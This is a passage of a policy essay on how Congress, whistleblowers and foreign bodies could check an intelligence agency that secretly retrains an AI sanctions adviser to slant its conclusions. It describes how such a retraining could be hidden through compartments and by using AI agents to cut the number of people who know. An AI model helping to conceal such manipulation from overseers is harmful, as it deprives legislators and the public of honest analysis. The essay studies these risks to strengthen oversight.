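Members of Congress have also proposed three broader bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Main power over companies |
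|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

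The bills probably wouldn't cover a model that an agency had retrained for itself. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a set of duties for "frontier labs". The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, applied to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That phrase doesn't easily describe an intelligence agency.

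The director's retraining would also have been tiny by that measure. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and the engineers trained it on 500 assessments of 5,000 tokens (word fragments) each, going through them ten times. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × 10¹² × (500 × 5,000 × 10) = 1.5 × 10²⁰

That is less than two millionths of the threshold. The July version counted later modifications together with the original training run, so the retrained model would still have qualified as a frontier model, but it isn't clear that the agency would have qualified as its developer. The danger would also have fallen outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which the Office of Rep. Trahan defined by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

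Extending these bills to government models would not help much. The regulator would be another part of the executive branch, and companies that need its permission to release a model would have one more reason to please officials.

Congress can write rules for the government's own AI. In June 2026, Senator Schiff introduced a separate bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

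### Treating an AI system like a nominee

The most developed proposal for putting government AI under legislative control is *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI. He argues that a president depends on soldiers and civil servants, who may resist abuses because they have their own values, owe a duty to the Constitution and can be prosecuted. An AI system built only to obey would not fear prosecution or worry about its reputation. One system might eventually do the work of a whole department, and its design would then matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate must confirm.

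O'Keefe had earlier argued for "law-following AI", meaning government systems designed to obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise. He still wants that, but accepts that laws have gaps and that a clever system will find them. The sanctions case falls into one of these gaps, so a law-following AI agent could have done the retraining without objection. A law against such retraining would expose the director to penalties and also give the agent a reason to refuse.

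Under his scheme, Congress would list "protected uses" of AI, where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would do little good. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. AI would be illegal in those uses unless a statute allowed it, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bars the army from domestic law enforcement without express authorisation. Congress would exempt narrow AI systems unlikely to displace many officials. It would also exempt testing and development, and fund them generously so that agencies had systems worth proposing.

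To deploy a system in a protected use, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, its permitted users and uses, and the later modifications allowed. Congress could then negotiate changes and pass a law approving that system alone. The law might expire after a few years, require regular reports, or void the approval if any condition is broken. Federal employees who wilfully used an unapproved system, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

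Congress would need its own experts to judge these requests. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), with cleared staff, secure computers and the skill to run its own evaluations and check other people's. Unlike an evaluator inside the GAO, it would have separate majority and minority staffs alongside a shared nonpartisan one. The majority would get more money, but the minority would always have experts it trusted.

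Advisers whose assessments go to ministers on war, sanctions or treaties seem to belong on his list of candidates. He leaves out the sanctions adviser because it analyses a foreign country, which is defensible because its errors don't put anyone in prison. But slanted foreign intelligence can lead a country into a war, which no later remedy undoes, and secretly corrupting that intelligence also deprives voters and legislators of a fair chance to object.

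### Why the approval has to be a law

Congress can't give its intelligence committees binding power to approve or reject each AI system, although that would be much quicker. The Supreme Court ruled out arrangements of that kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service decided not to deport him. A statute let either house of Congress cancel such decisions, and the House of Representatives cancelled this one by resolution. The Court held, by 7 to 2, that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A committee therefore can't lift a statutory ban on an AI system.

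O'Keefe's default ban gives Congress the advantage because agencies can't deploy an AI system until Congress authorizes it. A majority of either house can therefore stop a deployment by doing nothing. In the Senate, 41 members usually can, because it takes 60 votes to end debate. If agencies could instead deploy anything Congress hadn't prohibited, the president would veto any prohibition, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

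Arms sales show how little the weaker version achieves. Congress can block a foreign arms sale by passing a joint resolution, but it has never stopped one that way. In 2019 it passed three such resolutions on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The default ban would have to become law, and few presidents would want to sign it. It would have the best chance as part of a bill that a president finds hard to refuse. Trump vetoed the defense bill for 2021, but Congress overrode him within days because members of both parties wanted the bill.

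### What happens at the next retraining

Suppose Congress had approved the sanctions adviser by statute before the director retrained it. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the statute could permit changes that maintain core functionality, improve the interface or strengthen security, and forbid adapting the system to riskier uses. The director's retraining is neither a security patch nor a new use, but he would surely call it maintenance, arguing that an adviser biased against sanctions isn't working properly.

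Requiring a new law for every retraining would close that gap but would be unworkable. If agencies had 50 approved advisers and retrained each one every three months, Congress would have to pass 200 laws a year, and it usually passes only a few hundred in two years. An approval statute could sort changes by what they do:

| Change to an approved adviser | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Security repairs, interface changes | Allowed, with a log |
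| New instructions or sources | Allowed, if the agency keeps the old ones |
| Retraining that shifts the adviser's conclusions | Allowed for 90 days, with the old version stored and the reasons sent to Congress, whose experts compare the two |
| A new protected use | Forbidden without a new law |

The third rule needs a measure of "shifts". When Congress approved an adviser, the agency could file a few hundred questions about sanctions and other subjects with CAIRO. After each retraining, the old and new versions would both answer them. The agency could then repair a real bias immediately, but it would need an extension to keep the retrained adviser for longer than 90 days, and under *Chadha* an extension has to be another law. Congress could pass one law a year for all the advisers whose changes had caused no dispute.

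The penalties would still depend on a prosecutor who works for the president. O'Keefe models them on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided and threatens up to two years in prison. Apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted under it. In 2014 the Obama administration traded five Guantánamo Bay prisoners, who were sent to Qatar, for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. The GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken both that law and the Antideficiency Act, but nobody was punished. A president can also pardon a director who breaks a federal law. The penalties would do more to deter the engineers and the vendor, who can't count on a pardon and might face a different government's prosecutors within a few years.

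### Secrets inside Congress

The law requires presidents to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. That duty arguably covers the retraining already, but an agency could reply that it doesn't brief Congress on every software update. Even fully briefed legislators may be unable to evaluate what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's committee, learned in a closed briefing about secret surveillance of Americans' communications. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", could not consult his staff, and so could not evaluate the programme. A senator who heard that engineers had "recalibrated" the sanctions adviser would be in the same position, which is a good argument for CAIRO's cleared technical staff.

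A committee can subpoena documents, but the agency may have already destroyed the most important ones. The CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations in 2005, and Congress learned of it mainly from a newspaper two years later. A Senate committee still wrote a 6,700-page study of the interrogations, using the millions of pages of cables and emails that remained, and published a summary in 2014. By then, a prosecutor had decided against charges over the tapes. If a few engineers retrained an AI adviser in a week, they might leave only a single folder of records.

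An administration that refuses a subpoena can also delay compliance until it leaves office. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021, after Trump had left office. Congress can refer a refusal for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case.

### The power of the purse

Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but retraining costs so little that no committee would find it by reading the budget. A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations in the sanctions case would take about 100 chip-hours, or a few hundred dollars at commercial prices. By comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

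Withholding money works better when it threatens something the agency values more. The Senate's defense bill would limit officials' travel funds until they deliver certain reports, according to Field. The Senate Armed Services Committee also describes a ban on cutting American forces in Korea until the defense secretary certifies that the cut is in the national interest. Congress could similarly withhold part of the director's office budget until he certified in writing that the agency had reported every retraining and stored every earlier version. A false certificate would be a lie to Congress, which is easier to prove than a corrupt motive. Although *Chadha* means agencies don't have to follow informal requests from the committees that fund them, they also follow many of these because they will need money again next year.

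The Senate can also demand promises before it confirms an official. It could refuse to confirm a CIA director who wouldn't commit to keeping old versions of the agency's advisers. But nobody can enforce the promise afterwards, and a president can sometimes use an acting official instead. Richard Grenell, who delayed the memo on election interference in 2020, was running ODNI without the Senate's confirmation for that job.

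### A loyal majority, and a gridlocked one

The majority controls most of these tools. If the president's party controls both houses, its committee chairs can decline to issue subpoenas, and its members can approve a slanted adviser or repeal the ban. The minority can still usually delay an approval in the Senate, and any member can reveal a secret in a floor speech without being prosecuted, though colleagues can punish them. An old statute also lets small groups on two oversight committees request records from agencies, but the courts have not settled whether those members can enforce their requests. CAIRO's minority staff would help because they could examine an adviser without the majority's permission.

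Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the majority will no longer be loyal to the president. They could hold hearings, issue subpoenas and attach conditions to funding, but they couldn't pass a ban over Trump's veto without many Republican votes.

O'Keefe thinks it is reasonable to worry that a polarised Congress might block useful systems for reasons unrelated to their safety, or never vote on them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. But O'Keefe says he can't imagine the executive branch automating itself safely without more aggressive oversight from Congress. He adds that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that today's Congress is still closely involved in large defense purchases.

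That reply shows why Congress should be involved, but Congress might still decide badly or too late. Delay would do the most harm in intelligence work, where an agency might spend a year with an outdated adviser while a rival state used a better one. Agencies would then press for wider exemptions or describe their systems as tests. Putting all the approvals into the annual defense bill would reduce the delay, since that bill nearly always passes in the end. But it would also make it harder for a minority of senators to stop an adviser they objected to, because they would have to block the whole military's budget.

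For foreign intelligence advisers, a duty to report and preserve seems better than a requirement for approval in advance. It needs only one law, it doesn't block honest repairs, and the adviser won't be shut down because legislators miss a vote. O'Keefe's full scheme makes more sense for systems that choose whom to investigate or prosecute, where preventing abuse justifies a year's delay.

### Legislatures elsewhere

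*Chadha* binds only the United States, so other countries could require a simple parliamentary vote. In Germany, the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces abroad. In an emergency it can act first and ask afterwards, but it must withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses. An urgent retraining could follow the same procedure. The Bundestag has almost always agreed, though, because in a parliamentary system the government normally leads the majority.

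Rights for the minority therefore matter even more in a parliamentary system. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force a committee of inquiry, so the opposition could often start an investigation into the sanctions adviser without votes from the governing parties. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee includes opposition members and can see secret material, but the prime minister has to clear its reports before publication. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election. In a one-party state, the legislature would approve whatever adviser the leadership chose.

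## Can whistleblowers expose a classified change?

Auditors, judges and legislators can't act on a secret retraining until somebody tells them. In the sanctions case, only someone inside the agency or its supplier could do that, and most of the people who could notice something would see only part of what the director had done.

| Who | What they could notice | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
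| Engineers | The rewritten assessments and the training run | Whether new evidence justified the rewriting |
| Evaluators | A swing in the adviser's answers about sanctions | Who asked for it, and why |
| Contracting and security staff | An invoice, or a new list of cleared names | What the engineers did |
| Analysts and other users | Drafts that suddenly report progress | That anyone had retrained the model |
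| The supplier's cleared employees | A request for help, or a training run if the supplier hosts the model | The intelligence behind the old assessments |

The director can keep the people who carry out the change apart. Agencies divide highly classified work into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed in. The director could have an analyst rewrite old assessments, supposedly for a training course, and then tell the engineers retraining the model, who work in another compartment, that the new versions are corrections. Neither the analyst nor the engineers would know that the model was being trained on false assessments. A short access list also makes it easy to work out who complained.

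AI agents could shrink the group further. For illustration, suppose 20 people understand the programme and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. If AI agents rewrite the assessments, run the training and test the result, perhaps only three people need to know, and the chance falls to 27%. Three people picked by the director would probably also be more discreet than average. An AI agent that objected couldn't use the legal complaint procedure, which is only for employees.

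### From the engineer to Congress

An engineer who wanted to stay within the law would report an "urgent concern" under the National Security Act of 1947, as amended. Employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can use this procedure, and since 2024 so can former employees.

| Step | Deadline | How the executive can obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee complains to an inspector general | None | The Director of National Intelligence can forbid an investigation on national security grounds |
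| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible | 14 days after the employee confirms an intention to tell Congress | Agencies can be slow to hand over evidence, and the inspector general can't subpoena them |
| The Director forwards the complaint to the intelligence committees | 7 days | The Director can refuse |
| If the inspector general didn't find it credible, the employee asks the Director how to contact the committees securely | None | The Director can fail to answer |
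| The committees decide what to do | None | The executive can withhold the underlying records |

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. No court can review what the Director or the inspector general does under this procedure.

The table describes complaints to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all the agencies and works under the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA has a parallel procedure with its own inspector general, in which the agency's director forwards the complaint. If the sanctions adviser belonged to the CIA, an engineer who chose that procedure would have to rely on the person who ordered the retraining to forward the complaint.

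The law gives the engineer some protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an agency can't withhold something from the inspector general merely because it is in a compartment. If an investigation focuses on the head of an agency, the inspector general must tell the committees immediately, without waiting for the Director. Officials may not punish someone for an honest complaint. A 2024 amendment also protects people who properly report classified information they weren't cleared to see, according to PolicyRisk's unofficial copy of the current law, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2026). An analyst who accidentally found the folder of rewritten assessments could therefore report it.

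To get an audit started, the engineer would need to reveal only the subject and date of the retraining. An auditor who knows that somebody changed the adviser's answers about sanctions can test for the change with a handful of questions. But even the subject and date are probably classified, and an engineer who hasn't gone through the whole procedure may tell committee members only that a complaint exists and when it arrived.

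### Would the retraining count as an urgent concern?

An urgent concern can be a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in an intelligence activity. The engineer therefore wouldn't need to identify a law that the director broke. A lawsuit would need to, and would probably fail for that reason. Training an adviser to reach a conclusion chosen in advance is fairly easy to describe as an abuse. The engineer might also be able to cite a violation, since the executive order on classification forbids officials to classify anything to prevent embarrassment.

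The director's best reply would be to cite the same definition, which excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters", and say that the engineer simply disagrees with him about sanctions. The engineer should therefore avoid arguing that the sanctions are failing, and report that somebody rewrote several hundred assessments without new evidence and trained the adviser on them. The truth of that report wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of the policy.

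A second kind of urgent concern is making a false statement to Congress, or wilfully withholding information from it, about an important fact in how an intelligence activity is run. The retraining would fit this well if the director told the committees that the adviser's new assessments were independent analysis.

Subtler changes would be much harder to report. If engineers trained the adviser on ministers' approval ratings, it might slowly become more agreeable without anyone intending to mislead, and an engineer would see only a routine update. A law requiring agencies to log and report retraining would help, because failing to report it would be a violation whatever the motive.

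### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, then the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, found the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who had seven days to forward it.

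Maguire consulted the Justice Department. Its lawyers advised that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority, so the complaint was not an urgent concern and he didn't have to forward it. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. The House committee issued a subpoena, reporters found out what the complaint was about, and the committees received it on 25 September, about three weeks late.

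The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. On 3 April Trump notified Congress that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days because he had lost confidence in him. He put Atkinson on leave immediately, which defeated almost all of the purpose of the notice period. The administration still criticizes Atkinson's conduct. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses him of promoting the complaint aggressively and relying on a witness who had helped write the 2017 assessment of Russian interference. A witness's background is fair to question, but the White House's own record of the call confirmed that Trump had asked for an investigation of Biden.

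Congress closed both gaps in 2022. Within the executive branch, only the inspector general may now decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, and the problem no longer has to fall under the Director's authority. A president also can't put the inspector general on leave during the 30 days' notice without finding them a threat in the workplace. But the president can still remove an inspector general who forwards an unwelcome complaint. Trump ignored the notice period when he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general in January 2025.

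### The complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

The next major dispute concerned a step for which the 2022 changes had set no deadline. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee complained that somebody had restricted a highly classified report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, both for political purposes. According to Newsday (2026), the first allegation was against Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Much of the chronology comes from a letter by the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal charity. The letter gives one side's account but quotes official correspondence.

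Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, concluded on 4 June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. On 6 June the complainant asked for directions on contacting the committees. Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible and still could not assess the second. The complainant kept the right to go to Congress, but Gabbard's office did not provide the directions, although the inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month.

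The complaint reached Congress on 2 February 2026, 241 days after the complainant's request. The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, had it delivered by hand to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two parties' leaders in each house and the senior members of the intelligence committees. They could read it but not keep it or take notes.

Fox blamed the delay on the complexity of the classified material, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026). He wrote that he had prioritized the complaint since the day after he took office in October. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* instead says a series of front-page articles forced him to release it. Gabbard said her acting general counsel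 had never told her the complainant was waiting for directions. Her press secretary called the complaint baseless and pointed out that Gabbard hadn't chosen Johnson, who had joined the inspector general's office under President Biden (PBS News' *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*).

Members of Congress split along party lines. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairs of the two committees, rejected the complaint, and Cotton called it an effort to undermine policies that the president's critics disliked. Senator Warner said the law had required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days, and accused her of trying to bury it. Gabbard's office replied that the law sets no deadline for giving directions, and the complainant's lawyers conceded that this might be "technically correct".

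The evidence of delay is much stronger than the evidence for the original allegations, which outsiders can't judge. Johnson's second finding counts against the first allegation. But the delay would be just as serious if the complaint were weak, because the procedure exists so that Congress can judge a complaint's strength for itself.

In the sanctions case, an engineer would have three further reasons to worry. The first is that the two inspectors general disagreed about what counts as an urgent concern. Johnson thought that restricting a report for political purposes would be one, whereas Fox wrote that he would not have treated the complaint as one and that he had forwarded it out of respect for Johnson's decision. Whether slanting an adviser for political purposes counted as an urgent concern could therefore depend on who held the office.

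The Director may also have her own person in the inspector general's office. According to a Washington Post article that Whistleblower Aid quotes, Gabbard placed Dennis Kirk, an adviser who reported to her, there in May 2025, before Johnson had ruled on the complaint. Gabbard's office said that Kirk was part of a transition team and had found political bias among the inspector general's staff. Whichever account is right, an engineer would reasonably wonder who might read a complaint.

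Finally, Congress may receive a complaint without the evidence behind it. The Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report central to the complaint, and Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which protects a president's private deliberations. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes called this unprecedented in a letter of 24 February (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They added that the complaint was heavily redacted and that the complainant still had no directions. If eight busy legislators read about the sanctions adviser but had no notes, technical staff or copies of the rewritten assessments, they could do very little to establish whether the retraining was proper.

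### What section 306 would change

At present, an employee whose complaint the inspector general didn't find credible may contact the committees only after getting directions from the Director. Section 306 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, would let the employee go ahead if the Director hadn't given any within seven days. The same rule would apply to the CIA's director. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes the section in its report as requiring inspectors general to give guidance within seven days, but the bill contains no such requirement. The bill's version is better for the employee, who wouldn't have to force an official to respond before contacting the committees.

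If section 306 had been law in 2025, the complainant might have reached the committees in mid-June instead of waiting until February. Gabbard could still have disputed when the seven days began, because they run from when the employee gives the Director a statement "through the Inspector General", and she said her lawyer hadn't told her directions were due. A dated receipt from the inspector general's office would help prevent that dispute.

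A Director could also answer on the sixth day with directions that are hard to use, such as permission to brief only the Gang of Eight. Section 306 wouldn't help with a repeat of 2019, because the right to contact the committees directly applies only when the inspector general doesn't find a complaint credible or fails to pass it on accurately. If the inspector general finds a complaint credible and the Director refuses to forward it, the employee has no such right, so a stronger complaint can be easier to block. Congress could fix this by letting the inspector general send credible complaints straight to the committees.

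Senator Wyden proposed broader changes to whistleblower law when the Senate Intelligence Committee considered the bill. The committee rejected them 9 to 8, with every Republican voting against them.

### Company staff

A company employee with a security clearance can use the urgent-concern procedure too, if the company contracts with an intelligence agency. Protection from the employer is the weak point, because the law forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff but leaves enforcement to the executive branch. A more general law lets most federal contractors' employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting abuses, but it excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. An engineer who lost their job for reporting the sanctions programme would therefore probably have to seek help from the same government whose wishes the company had followed.

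The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would strengthen protections for AI companies' staff who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Labor Department and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It would protect only lawful disclosures, so staff would still have to take classified facts to someone cleared to hear them. It would not protect engineers employed by the agency itself.

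California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects AI company employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so a slanted assessment doesn't qualify. A state also can't authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. Even if the law covered slanted assessments, an employee could tell California's attorney general that a company had made its ordinary model flatter officials, but couldn't report the same change to a classified version.

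These limits matter because companies may treat talking to outsiders as misconduct. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how, not whether, to communicate with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

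The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company is entitled to protect some information even from an evaluator it works with, and staff can break confidentiality rules for good reasons or bad ones. But the dispute ended three people's careers at the company even though it involved no classified information or government adviser. California's act protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it probably wouldn't cover reports to a private evaluator like METR. If outside auditors are going to check government models, the law should also protect employees who answer their questions.

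### Going to the press

An engineer who gave up on official channels could tell a journalist about the change, but that would probably be a crime. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, anyone who wilfully gives national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offence. The government has to show that the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country, but courts generally don't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison for sending a news site a single report about Russian hacking aimed at American elections.

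Even a disclosure to Congress can lead to threats of prosecution. On 3 February 2026 the lawyer in the Gabbard dispute wrote that he would give the committees an unclassified briefing if he received no directions (Whistleblower Aid). Gabbard's office then warned that the legal team would risk prosecution if they disclosed classified information to Congress, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard whistleblower hits her with ultimatum over secret complaint*. An agency can also revoke an employee's security clearance. This usually ends a career in intelligence, and courts are reluctant to question the decision.

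There is a serious case for these penalties. The old assessments in the sanctions case drew on agents' reports, so publishing them might help the neighbour find the agents. The engineer couldn't judge that risk, and might also be wrong about the retraining, since an honest repair would look much the same to someone with access to only one compartment. In a statement on the Gabbard complaint, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, called the duty to safeguard classified information "paramount" (Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026)). If every employee could decide which secrets to publish, foreign agents would have good reason not to trust the agency.

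Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 support both sides. He took a huge number of documents, and most of them had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. But one was a secret court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA its customers' call records in bulk. Months earlier, the Supreme Court had dismissed the *Clapper* case because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. With the leaked order, other plaintiffs could show that the government had collected their records, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. Official channels had not produced that result in the seven years between the judges' first approval of the programme and the leaks.

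The argument for secrecy is strongest for the assessments and much weaker for the fact that a retraining took place. A narrow legal defence could reflect that difference, perhaps by covering someone who reported a retraining through official channels, received no answer within a fixed time, and then disclosed only that it had happened and which subject it concerned.

Canada already has something similar. People permanently bound to secrecy there can argue that a disclosure was in the public interest, but normally only if they first raised the matter with a senior official and then with an independent review body, and got no response within a reasonable time. Britain's Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence, although juries sometimes acquit and prosecutors sometimes drop cases as if it did. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an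 American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. Prosecutors charged her, then dropped the case on the first day of her trial. An engineer in a one-party state could not expect a jury or a newspaper willing to print the story, and might have to look for help abroad.

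## Can other countries or international bodies apply pressure?

An engineer could seek help abroad from governments, courts and international bodies whose members the director can't dismiss. But to pressure the director's government, they would need a rule to invoke or something it wants, and the main international rules on AI make an exception for national security.

### The national security exceptions

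The EU's AI Act is probably the most extensive AI law in the world, but Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a state or a company runs them. The exclusion applies to systems used "with or without modification", so it covers a commercial model that an intelligence agency has retrained. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the exclusion follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

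Because the exclusion covers only AI used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes, if a European agency's sanctions adviser also helped the police choose which companies to investigate, the Act would apply to that use. It also applies to AI in civilian ministries. But its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses such as policing, hiring and border control, which don't include briefing ministers on foreign policy. Removing the exclusion would therefore do little by itself to keep AI advisers candid.

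*The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when governments made telecoms companies hand over data for national security. By the same reasoning, EU law might reach a company that retrains an adviser for an agency, but probably not an agency that does its own retraining.

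The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States and Britain signed it that day. Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lets a government exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the convention does not cover national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exemption a blanket one. This slightly overstates it, because exempt activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. A critic could argue that the director failed to respect those institutions when he misled ministers and parliament. But the convention has no court to hear that argument, only a conference of its member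 governments.

Britain has proposed a third agreement, the "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for it on 30 November 2026 and hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

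The retrained sanctions adviser would pass the first of these, since it does what the director wants. The second and third concern developers, and it would help to reword them slightly so that "developer" includes any public body that retrains a model. Governments would probably then ask for the usual national security exception.

The compact has no agreed text yet. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

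### Britain's secret order to Apple

Outsiders have sometimes affected secret state powers without a treaty. In January 2025, according to The Washington Post, Britain's home secretary ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud data. The order was a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids a company to reveal that it has received one. The dispute was about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple can't unlock most of their data even under a court order.

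The Post reported the order on 7 February. Its sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant advising the United States on encryption, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Apple couldn't comment, but on 21 February it announced that it was withdrawing the feature in Britain, so anyone there who tried to turn it on could see that something had happened. The supplier of a sanctions adviser has no public customers, so it couldn't send a signal like that.

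Apple challenged the order in the tribunal. The government first asked the judges to keep even the existence of the hearing secret, which they said would be "a truly extraordinary step". It then asked them to hide who was suing whom, and about what. British judges must accept the government's view of a security risk unless it is irrational or legally flawed, but the tribunal ruled on 7 April 2025 that publishing these basic details would do no harm.

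Meanwhile the US government was pressing Britain to give way. President Trump compared the order to "something… that you hear about with China", and his intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, called such orders an egregious violation of Americans' privacy. On 19 August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says the new order reportedly targeted only "British users", though how it defines them is not public. Officials told the Financial Times that the US was no longer pushing Britain to withdraw the order.

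The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. In February the Information Commissioner had allowed the Home Office to keep refusing to say whether it held any information about a notice (the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). But on 19 November the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received one. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice while the Home Office refused to confirm that it existed.

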